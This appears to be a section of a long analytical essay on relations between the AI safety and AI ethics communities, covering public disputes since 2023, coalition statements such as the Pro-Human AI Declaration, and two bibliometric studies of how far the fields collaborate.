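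Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a large technical literature on safety has little to do with extinction. It doesn't show that existential risk is marginal to AI safety because, as they acknowledge, they mostly left out the preprints and forums that people who fear extinction rely on. They also searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", but not for "fairness" or "bias". As a result, the review includes plenty of engineering research, but its search did not target much of AI ethics.

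A broader definition of "safety" would do little for Khlaaf and Myers West, who complain that the word has already become too vague. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. AI ethics researchers who feel left out want the word to cover more, while engineers want it to commit its users to something they can test. Both could get what they want if the field's name were broad and the names of its methods stayed strictly defined. Medicine, for example, includes everything from surgery to counseling, but a doctor can't call any promising experience with a drug a randomized trial.

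Being included in "AI safety" could be another way for AI ethics researchers to lose control of their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits, but someone has to decide how to compare those merits. A funder who multiplies the number of possible deaths by their probability may call an audit of court software "AI safety" and then rank it last. The auditors would by then have lost the argument that their work belongs to a field with its own standards. The broader definition would give them some power if they sat on the panel that chose the method of comparison.

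Some objections to AI may not fit a definition based on harm. Burrell told Hendrix that she found much of the research on algorithmic fairness too narrow, because it covered how to distribute a benefit but not what people lose when a machine decides for them. Even if a court program made fewer mistakes than a judge, and made them equally often for every group, a defendant might still want a person to decide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition could include that objection only if losing a say in the decision counts as a harm. If AI safety researchers decide by themselves whether it does, they will have expanded their field without sharing control of it.

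## How gestures toward bias and labor harms were received

People worried about extinction have reached out to the AI ethics field several times since 2023, in a policy paper, in open letters and most recently in a declaration with labor unions. Public responses from the best-known AI ethics researchers are hard to find. They said more about the people giving the warnings, and some of their anger stemmed from earlier events at Google.

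### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about machines becoming smarter than people. On May 2, the journalist Jake Tapper asked him whether he wished he had given more support to earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. According to the rush transcript from CNN (2023), Hinton said that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company. He added that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outgrowing human intelligence and taking over.

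Tapper asked Hinton about solidarity, and Hinton answered partly by ranking dangers. He never said whether he regretted anything, so the ranking sounded like his reason for not supporting Gebru. A kinder reading is that he could hardly have raised his own alarm in 2020, since he described himself as "just a scientist who suddenly realized" how smart these systems were getting. But he could have defended a colleague's right to publish even if he didn't share her concerns.

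According to Fortune (2023), Margaret Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's ouster. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the same complaint in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* and called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". Whittaker says Google forced her out in 2019 after she organized employees against a military contract, while Google says she chose to leave.

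Whittaker also gave a practical reason why his silence mattered. Employees can warn about a danger only if they can do so safely, and they have a reason to keep quiet when a company punishes people who speak up and senior colleagues say nothing. This matters to people who fear extinction too, whatever they think of Gebru's paper, because they also depend on employees to report dangerous models.

Part of the quarrel was over the word "existential". According to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary*, AI safety researchers use it for human extinction, while AI ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. In the first sense, Hinton's comparison was almost true by definition, since Gebru and her co-authors had not written about extinction. In the second sense, he was telling people who had lost their freedom or livelihood that nothing so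 serious had happened to them. Whittaker understood him in the second sense and paraphrased him as saying, "Those aren't existential to me."

Some of Hinton's critics overstated how closely his concerns matched those of Gebru's team. The Daily Dot quoted a social media user who said his concerns were "the very same" ones over which Google had silenced her team. The concerns overlapped, because Hinton also worried about floods of false text and images. But the Stochastic Parrots paper contains nothing about machines taking over, so Hinton was right that the concerns were different.

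### Bender's objection to "schism"

That July, after two journalists asked her about the apparent "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, Emily Bender published the essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. In the opening, which OODA Loop reprinted, she argues that a schism is a break in something that was once whole, so the word wrongly implies that the two groups used to be one.

The word matters because it affects what each side owes the other. If one field has split in two, both sides should try to repair the damage, and a researcher who refuses looks petty. But if the two were always separate, safety advocates who want an alliance are asking for something new, and AI ethics researchers may decline without damaging an existing relationship.

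The history mostly supports Bender. *Views on AI aren't binary*, by Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas, traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. It traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, which a community focused on existential risk later took up. According to the paper, the two groups have in many cases never substantively interacted.

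However, groups don't need a shared past to work together. Steelworkers and environmentalists have campaigned jointly against toxic chemicals without ever belonging to the same movement. Bender's refusal rests more on her other claims. She described the safety side's fears as "fantasies" and argued that elites would probably be the last people AI harms. Bristow and his co-authors cite her essay as an example of critics who trace all of the safety side's concerns to eugenics and find nothing of value in them. Someone who believes that would have no reason to want an alliance, even if the two fields had a shared past.

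### Three offers in 2023

Critics answered the May 2023 extinction statement by pointing to exploited labor, stolen data and AI's effect on the climate, as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported. Within days the Center for AI Safety, which had released the statement, published a short paper endorsing existing policy proposals to address both present and future harms. The paper supported legal liability for harm caused by AI and scrutiny of general-purpose models throughout their development, and credited both proposals to the AI Now Institute. It also supported human oversight of high-risk systems, a proposal it took from the European Union's AI Act.

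The Center thus credited AI ethics researchers with something they had actually recommended, which the Future of Life Institute had failed to do in the pause letter's footnote. It didn't need anyone's consent to endorse a published proposal. However, SB 1047, the California bill that the Center's political arm sponsored in 2024, would have made developers liable for catastrophes but not for discrimination. The Center had borrowed a proposal that also covered ordinary harms, yet the bill it worked hardest for left them out. One bill can't cover everything, and a narrow one may have seemed easier to pass. It is unclear whether the AI Now Institute ever answered the paper.

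In August 2023, the AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* that doomsday risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of an essay by Bristow and his co-authors, cited their piece to show that the two sides care about the same root causes: competitive pressure, weak accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. A company racing its rivals has a reason to release a model before checking whether it discriminates or whether anyone can control it. A rule that slows the company down could help with both problems. The citation is a friendly response, though it came from people already trying to bring the sides together. The four-question test hardly applies to Brauner and Chan's essay, because they had no budget to move and no committee seats to offer.

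The Future of Life Institute made a more substantial offer on October 25 with Encode Justice, a youth organization of nearly 900 people. Sneha Revanur had founded the group as a teenager in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores from the kind of software that ProPublica had found to be biased in Florida. Their *AI Licensing for a Better Future* asked Congress for a federal licensing system. Independent evaluators would examine AI systems for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control, and a developer of an advanced system would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" before releasing it.

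The proposal also covered "high-risk use cases of narrow AI", so it could have applied to court software already in use, unlike the pause the institute had proposed seven months earlier. The two organizations wrote that industry should not dominate policymaking. They listed algorithmic bias and job losses among present harms, but not the treatment of data workers, and they credited no researchers.

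Encode Justice plainly consented to the partnership, since it was a co-author and had an equal place on the letterhead. The later shift in priorities is harder to interpret. Encode Justice went on to co-sponsor SB 1047 and later dropped "Justice" from its name. Its members may simply have become convinced that catastrophic risk was urgent, but the youth group seems to have moved at least as far toward the institute's priorities as the institute did toward the group's.

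It is also unclear how AI ethics researchers received the letter. Those who suspected regulatory capture had reason to be wary of it, because Sam Altman had asked the Senate that May to require AI licensing.

### Seats at Bletchley Park

A week after that letter, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit gave some attention to present harms beyond its single roundtable on democracy and civil rights. The declaration the governments signed mentioned fairness and "bias mitigation", and the guest list included the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that studies the social effects of data and AI.

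On October 30, two days before the summit opened, more than a hundred organizations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that this was not enough. The signatories included Britain's Trades Union Congress and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. They wrote that the summit had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI, and called it a missed opportunity.

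Some people with access to official discussions of AI were also dissatisfied. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Alondra Nelson among its signatories. They objected to treating "a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts" on AI, because it could further concentrate power and lead to rules unfit for purpose. They wanted more people included in the discussions, particularly from outside the Global North.

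Selznick warned about committee seats that carry little power, which helps explain why an invitation didn't satisfy AI ethics researchers. The organizers at Bletchley chose the subjects before the guests arrived, and there is no sign that the researchers' presence changed any decision.

A broader agenda doesn't guarantee more power. The French government devoted far more of its own AI summit in February 2025 to work and the public interest, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration.

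### From superintelligence to labor unions

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, in which it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that the statement lists economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as risks, along with extinction and loss of control.

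Requiring public support would give people outside the industry a say, at least in principle. But the statement is a faint gesture toward AI ethics, since it does not mention bias or data workers. The organizers sought support from other groups. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) lists signatories ranging from a British prince to President Trump's former chief strategist. CBS News described Bannon's inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's political movement. No prominent AI ethics researcher seems to have replied directly.

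The institute's next project involved organized labor. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes a January 2026 conference in a New Orleans hotel where none of the roughly 90 attendees knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics. The conference led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles released on March 4. Its endorsers include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

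Several principles match what AI ethics researchers have demanded for years. Under them, companies must describe their systems' capabilities honestly, remain liable for harm, and have no undue influence over the rules that govern them, and people could have their personal data removed from training sets. The preamble also warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself", which sounds much like Gebru and Torres. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors attributed the institute's own outlook to longtermism. The resemblance doesn't show that anyone borrowed from Gebru and Torres, though, since religious conservatives have long had their own objections to transhumanism. In the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), a fellow at the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal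 government of "a transhumanist project".

None of the 33 principles mentions bias, discrimination or workers. The preamble warns that machines will replace people in most jobs, and one principle calls for sharing AI's benefits broadly, but the document does not cover wages, bargaining rights or the people who label data. The institute's 2023 letter with Encode Justice had listed algorithmic bias first among present challenges. Leaving bias out may have been necessary to form a coalition that stretches from progressive Democrats to Steve Bannon, although nobody involved has said so.

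Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, endorsed the declaration. In 2023 she had said that Hinton's warnings distracted people from the corporations that control AI, and that his scenario was "largely kind of made up". She was willing to sign alongside people who fear extinction, but she may not have changed her mind about the risk, because a person can sign the declaration out of concern about corporate power alone.

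As of May 2026, the list of endorsers did not include Gebru, Bender, Mitchell, Alex Hanna, DAIR or the AI Now Institute. They may have refused, or the organizers may never have asked them. Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute appears to have replied to the declaration. The Tech Policy Lab reported that Bender was still criticizing AI companies' own warnings that month, calling them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

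The unions clearly consented to the declaration, because they endorsed it under their own names. They may also have had some say in its content. Hardin writes that the coalition drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, though the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) notes that the institute wrote the preamble itself. There is no public record of what the unions asked for or failed to get.

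The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, and it agreed to help Florida's state agencies build a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. These efforts address real, present harms, but they mostly concern children and chatbots, and the money did not help defendants who were given wrong risk scores.

The alliance with the unions also raises the question of who may speak for the people AI harms. An actors' union has a better claim to represent actors than any academic, so the Future of Life Institute did not need AI ethics researchers' permission to work with one. But American actors and teachers are in a very different position from data workers in Kenya, and no organization on the list appears to be a data workers' group. The AFL-CIO had protested in 2023 that the Bletchley summit marginalized workers. A little over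 two years later, its technology institute endorsed a text that a safety organization had helped write, but the workers who filtered ChatGPT's training data were still missing from it.

### Why advocates reached out

Some people worried about extinction evidently care about both kinds of harm. The day after the extinction statement, a backer told Michigan Public (2023) that AI's existing harms fall more heavily on minorities, and that facial recognition works less well on Black people and has led to false arrests. In the best-known study on the subject, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

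The same speaker also called AI's harms "a spectrum" and said the risks would almost certainly grow as systems became more capable. This may well be right, but it uses a false arrest as the first step in an argument about future risks. A listener who accepts that AI has already sent innocent people to jail will find it easier to believe that worse is coming. The speaker may have meant only to answer the interviewer's question about existing harms, but a critic could still reasonably ask what the speaker proposes to do about the arrests.

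Safety advocates often have to persuade people that they are not talking about science fiction. In Asia Times, a signatory of the superintelligence statement responded to this problem by pointing to the companies' plans, writing that "what was once science fiction has become a concrete engineering goal". That argument doesn't depend on present harms. None of these advocates said outright that they bring up bias or labor to make extinction sound more plausible.

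There is better evidence that advocates saw present discontent as a political opening. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that popular anger at AI companies had given the safety movement a new opportunity, and that its new allies didn't necessarily share its most extreme fears. According to the institute's release, the advertising campaign will engage "the millions of Americans who are already feeling AI's impact". That approach fits the findings of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper that examined which messages about AI move the public. Philip Trippenbach, one of its authors, is strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, and both he and the foundation endorsed the declaration.

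Choosing a message because it works is ordinary politics. Unions do it too, and they presumably joined because the institute could offer money and attention. This becomes co-optation if the advocates drop bias and labor harms once they win a ban on superintelligence. Nobody can know yet whether they will, because they have not won that ban.

### Complaints from the safety side

Safety advocates have their own grievances, many of which Bristow and his co-authors collect in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They say that critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and that working only on algorithmic harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also object to critics calling their concerns a fetish, a pseudo-religion and "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. The essay's 2023 version quotes someone describing a taboo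 under which "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person" and have trouble finding work.

Both sides question each other's motives. AI ethics researchers suspect that extinction warnings serve companies or an ideology. In the title of a 2023 forum post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called the claim that one AI risk distracts from another a "thinly-disguised fight over group status". Bristow and his co-authors suggest that people who think a rogue AI is practically impossible struggle to believe that intelligent people really worry about it, so they look for another motive, such as money. People who think the danger is obvious have the same trouble with those who deny it.

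Safety researchers' direct questions made things worse. The 2023 version mentions anecdotes about safety researchers who attended AI ethics conferences and asked people why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such questioning may be normal and even friendly in the safety community, but the AI ethics researchers felt interrogated and came away trusting the visitors less.

The AI ethics researchers' complaints are more serious than those from people in AI safety, however. Ethics researchers insulted people in safety, which is unpleasant and may have discouraged some from speaking. But Google ended Gebru's and Mitchell's employment, and companies that had penalized people for raising algorithmic harms later invested heavily in alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. An apology for harsh words would not resolve the ethics researchers' complaints.

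### Terms for an alliance

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas reject the idea that there are two camps. People disagree about many separate questions, such as how capable AI will become, whether companies have too much power, and whether developers should release models openly. Someone's view on one of these doesn't reliably predict their views on the others. Several signatories of the pause letter, for example, worried more about content moderators and job losses than about extinction.

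In 2023 the essay pointed to small efforts at contact, including informal sessions alongside the FAccT conference and a workshop at Stanford. The 2024 version recommends five strategies: setting up institutions with separate teams for different concerns, collaborating broadly, testing disputed claims empirically, publicly agreeing with the other side where it is right, and making control of AI more democratic. Separate teams are probably the easiest to arrange and the least useful by themselves, because someone still has to divide the budget among them, which is what the quarrel over priorities is about.

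Bristow and his co-authors acknowledge that some people oppose bridging the divide. They believe these opponents are a minority but report no survey, and they withhold references to them to protect the individuals involved. They say many others would support working together in return for reasonable concessions. Some AI ethics researchers want the safety side to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies and so partly enables the harms those companies cause, "regardless of the validity of that concern".

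Safety advocates would find it harder to acknowledge that extinction warnings may have added to the AI industry's influence than to include a sentence about bias, because they would be admitting something about their own conduct. In its letter with Encode Justice and in the Pro-Human Declaration, the Future of Life Institute criticizes the industry's influence but does not make this admission.

A safety advocate could honestly decline to concede that the warnings help AI companies, because the evidence is mixed and in 2026 some of the warnings were used to support a lawsuit against those companies. But it would be hard to deny that companies can use a sincere warning for their own purposes, and sometimes have. The published abstract of *Views on AI aren't binary* notes that corporations can co-opt stories about powerful AI for financial gain, whether or not the stories are true. When that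 happens, the companies are co-opting safety researchers' work, which gives those researchers a grievance in common with AI ethics researchers.

Since 2023 some people who fear extinction have gone further and argued that they and the ethics researchers already have the same opponent. They say a few companies decide what to build and everyone else bears the risk, whether AI is a clumsy text predictor or close to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, now accuses those companies of concentrating extraordinary power "within a handful of billionaires and their machines". Gebru and her co-authors had already complained about the concentration of power when they replied to the institute's pause letter.

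AI ethics groups and people who want a ban on superintelligence also agree that companies are not bound to build it. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated decisions, criticizes leading AI proponents in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) for treating superintelligence as inevitable. A campaign to prohibit superintelligence makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

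But people who share an opponent can still want different remedies. A ban on superintelligence would leave biased hiring programs in use, and a strict law on hiring programs wouldn't stop a company from training a model it couldn't control. An alliance is more likely to last if it backs rules that serve both purposes, and liability is the most promising of these. The Center for AI Safety endorsed it in 2023, the Pro-Human Declaration calls for it, and Gebru accused AI executives in October 2026 of lobbying to escape it. If companies had to pay for the damage their systems do, a wrongly arrested man could sue, and a developer would have a reason to hold back a model it didn't understand.

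Lawmakers will probably test such an alliance. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden some state laws on AI. If Congress proposed a much stricter version that satisfied people who fear extinction but canceled the states' protections against algorithmic discrimination, safety groups would have to decide whether to accept it. Rejecting it would give AI ethics researchers better evidence of an alliance than any joint letter has.

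## How far the two research communities work together

No law has yet tested an alliance between the two communities, but researchers did not need legislation to form one. Joint papers are a good sign of cooperation because writing one takes months and requires agreement on a question, a method and a conclusion. Two recent studies searched publication records for cooperation and both found little, though some of their headline numbers measure something narrower than they appear to.

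### Sorting 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers from the two fields write papers together. They call the divide a "schism", the word Bender objects to. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four covered machine learning in general, five covered language processing, and three, including FAccT and AIES, specialized in ethics or safety.

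Roytburg and Miller searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". The search returned 11,831 papers. In a trial on papers they had labeled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41 percent for safety terms and 56 percent for ethics terms, so they had a language model read each title and abstract and discard papers that were not mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

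A paper counted as safety if it contained only safety keywords (2,874 papers), as ethics if it contained only ethics keywords (2,959), and as mixed if it contained both (609). Each author received a combined score based on their papers. The main analysis covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

### A network of seven authors

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the percentage of co-author links that join two people from the same field.

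Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study safety and have all written papers with one another. David, Esi and Farid study ethics and have done the same. Grace has written one safety paper with Carla and two ethics papers with David, so she counts as mostly an ethics researcher. Of the network's eight links, only the one between Carla and Grace connects the two fields. The other seven join people from the same field, so homophily is 7/8, or 87.5 percent.

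Ana can reach Esi only through Carla, Grace and David, in four steps. Every route from Ana, Ben or Carla to David, Esi or Farid passes through Grace. If she leaves academia, six links remain, none of them between the two groups, and homophily rises to 100 percent.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-author links were between researchers in the same field (homophily), compared with about 50 percent if two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to field. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share rose to 90.7 percent. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers supply more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The detailed results instead give this finding for authors, with the best-connected 5 percent lying on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers.

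### What the 83 percent measures

Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1 percent as collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But they count 51 percent of the authors in the main analysis as mixed.

Someone who has written only for one field can't have written a paper with someone who has written only for the other, because that paper would have put at least one of them in the mixed group. Homophily among strict specialists would therefore be 100 percent by definition. The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation used just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned mixed authors to whichever field they were closer to, as with Grace. Many of the people counted in the 83.1 percent have thus worked on both subjects.

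The method also makes co-authors look alike, because a shared paper pushes everyone who wrote it toward the same label. For someone with only two papers, that paper is half the record. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling doesn't correct for this effect.

Roytburg and Miller also built a second network that mostly avoids the problem. They linked papers that share an author and labeled each paper from its own text. Homophily was 71.2 percent, still well above chance, but links from safety papers led to ethics papers slightly more often than to other safety papers. They attribute the lower figure to a few people who publish in both fields.

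The finding about the top 5 percent of authors is weaker than it sounds. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent still carried 86.4 percent of the routes. In most academic networks, a few prolific people connect many of the others, so losing them would also cut off many researchers from others in their own field.

The separation between the fields is similarly modest when measured by distance in the network. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent in the randomly labeled network. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers. By seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

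The two fields are therefore partly separate, but the study can't show whether that is unusual. Cardiologists, for example, also write mostly with each other, and Roytburg and Miller give no figures for other neighboring fields. They also combine all six years into one network, so their results can't show whether the quarrels of 2023 drove people apart.

The keywords may also have put papers in the wrong field. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although ethics researchers have long studied how to explain automated decisions. "AI regulation" is on the ethics list, so a paper on licensing dangerous models could count as ethics. The language model's instructions included, as an example of safety research, a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content. People can do such work without fearing extinction, and many who do fear it publish on forums or as preprints, which the study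 left out. The study therefore reveals little about the people whom critics accuse of co-optation.

### Four ways of engaging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints in their comparison of the two fields. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. They collected 1,780 safety papers, starting from their earlier review of the field and adding work from 35 organizations and several individual researchers. The collection ends in July 2025.

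They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two questions. *Engagement* is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. *Integration* is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
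| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Confrontational papers try to discredit the other field, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that AI systems often lack. Bridging papers examine the disagreement but also produce something both fields can use.

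Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement, the category that contains 95.4 percent of the papers, as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper is also counted as disengaged if the subject never comes up. Someone who writes about how robots handle blurred images, for example, isn't refusing to discuss discrimination. Most papers in this category probably reflect ordinary specialization.

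The other categories hold so few papers that a few wrong scores could change the results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model's scores. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the explanations convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were.

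About 40 percent of safety papers mention AI ethics, compared with 25 percent of ethics papers that mention safety. The ethics papers that do so are about six times as likely to be confrontational as the safety papers that mention ethics. This fits the public dispute, in which AI ethics researchers have made most of the accusations.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence makes "superficial co-optation" easy, but the 72 papers in the coexistence category are the wrong place to look for it, because a paper had to argue that the two fields' concerns are connected to score high on integration. A safety paper with one perfunctory sentence about bias would score low on both questions and count as disengaged. About a third of the safety papers, some 600, mention ethics but still count as disengaged. If safety researchers mention bias as rhetorical cover, the examples are probably among those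 papers, along with many harmless passing remarks.

### Shared problems and separate methods

The two fields most often meet over whose values an AI system should follow. About 31 percent of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. Bridging papers might use a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study whose preferences the model should learn. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

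Technical work rarely crosses between the two communities. None of the 59 bridging papers is about making models more resistant to attack, the subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Safety researchers seldom use participatory methods, and AI ethics researchers have done little with the tools that safety researchers use to trace computations inside a model.

One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results might seem to be evidence of co-optation. Papers in the three rarer categories, which deal with both fields, discuss discrimination or related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42 to 50 percent, compared with 35 percent), but they work on fairness methods less often (18 to 25 percent, compared with 30 percent).

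However, these papers contain less of almost every kind of technical work, including safety researchers' own specialties. Many are presumably essays or policy papers, which mention hacking without offering technical fixes for it either. The results also combine papers from both fields, and the individual differences are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Some problems need both kinds of expertise. Researchers have found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematically studying how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other and who gets hurt as a result. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly.

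### Similarity over time

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two fields' papers are becoming more alike. A program converted each paper's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers has risen over the years, mainly because safety papers grew closer to the typical ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move toward safety in the same way.

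The similarity in subjects and wording could mean that safety researchers are learning from AI ethics, or that they are taking its ideas without credit. The program can't distinguish between the two because it doesn't check whether ideas are credited. Alternatively, both fields may have turned to studying language models after ChatGPT appeared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which could be making all scientific prose more alike.

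### A test for uncredited reuse

Neither study can settle whether safety researchers take ideas from AI ethics without acknowledgment. Co-authorship records show who wrote papers together, not whether researchers fairly credited the ideas they used. Publication records also don't show why people wrote what they did or whether their work influenced a law.

A citation study could show whether safety researchers credit AI ethics researchers for their ideas. It would start with ideas that clearly came from AI ethics, such as "model cards", which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed in 2019. These are short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Readers from both fields would go through safety papers with the reference lists removed, mark those that use the idea, and then check which of them cite the people who proposed it.

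The result would mean little without a comparison, because researchers stop citing the origin of an idea once everybody knows it, and some ideas occur to several people independently. The study should therefore also count how often general machine learning papers credit the same source. Suppose safety papers cite the original proposal in 40 percent of the cases where they use it. If other machine learning papers do so in 70 percent, safety researchers have a difference to explain. If the rate is 40 percent in both groups, the problem is a careless habit across the whole profession. A fair study would also check how often AI ethics papers credit the ideas they took from safety research.

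Nobody seems to have published a study of how the two communities cite each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts of references come closest, but they show only whether a paper mentions the other field, and many papers don't draw on that field at all. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes Roytburg and Miller's work as a study of citation patterns, but Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of how people receive one another's work.

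### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has tried to bring the two fields together. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organization that has joined the association, momentum toward international cooperation had stalled by the time IASEAI's steering committee first met in May 2024 under Stuart Russell. Russell had signed the pause letter. The association became a registered nonprofit in November 2024.

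Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson on the steering committee along with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Crawford and Tegmark seem an unusual pairing, since Crawford called warnings about superintelligence a distraction in 2016 and Tegmark's institute published the pause letter.

The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the French government's AI summit. ICT4Peace reported that Crawford presented there. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* names both Geoffrey Hinton and Margaret Mitchell as speakers. Less than two years earlier, Mitchell had been upset that Hinton had not spoken out at Google. Appearing at the same event doesn't mean they settled that disagreement, and Hinton spoke remotely, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's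 *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel there on AI, human values and social norms. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since announced that it is an affiliate.

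The association gives some of these groups a formal role. CDAC Network's director sits on the association's first council and leads a working group on transparency and the "right to know". There is no public example yet of such a member changing one of the association's decisions.

No prominent AI ethics researcher appears to have criticized the association publicly, and Gebru and Bender do not appear to have taken part. Some attendees have made milder complaints. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account of the first conference, reported that safety and governance dominated, while bias, labor and the environment were less prominent. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at the second conference, noted that even this association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks and review panels that include both fields.

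*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* cites their study to support nearly the opposite advice, that major conferences should separate the different meanings of "alignment" and choose reviewers for each. Specialists are better at catching mistakes in their own subject, and an AI ethics researcher may get a fairer reading from people who know the field. But a paper on how a toxicity filter treats minority dialects needs one reviewer who understands the filter and another who understands the dialects, and separate tracks make it harder to find both.
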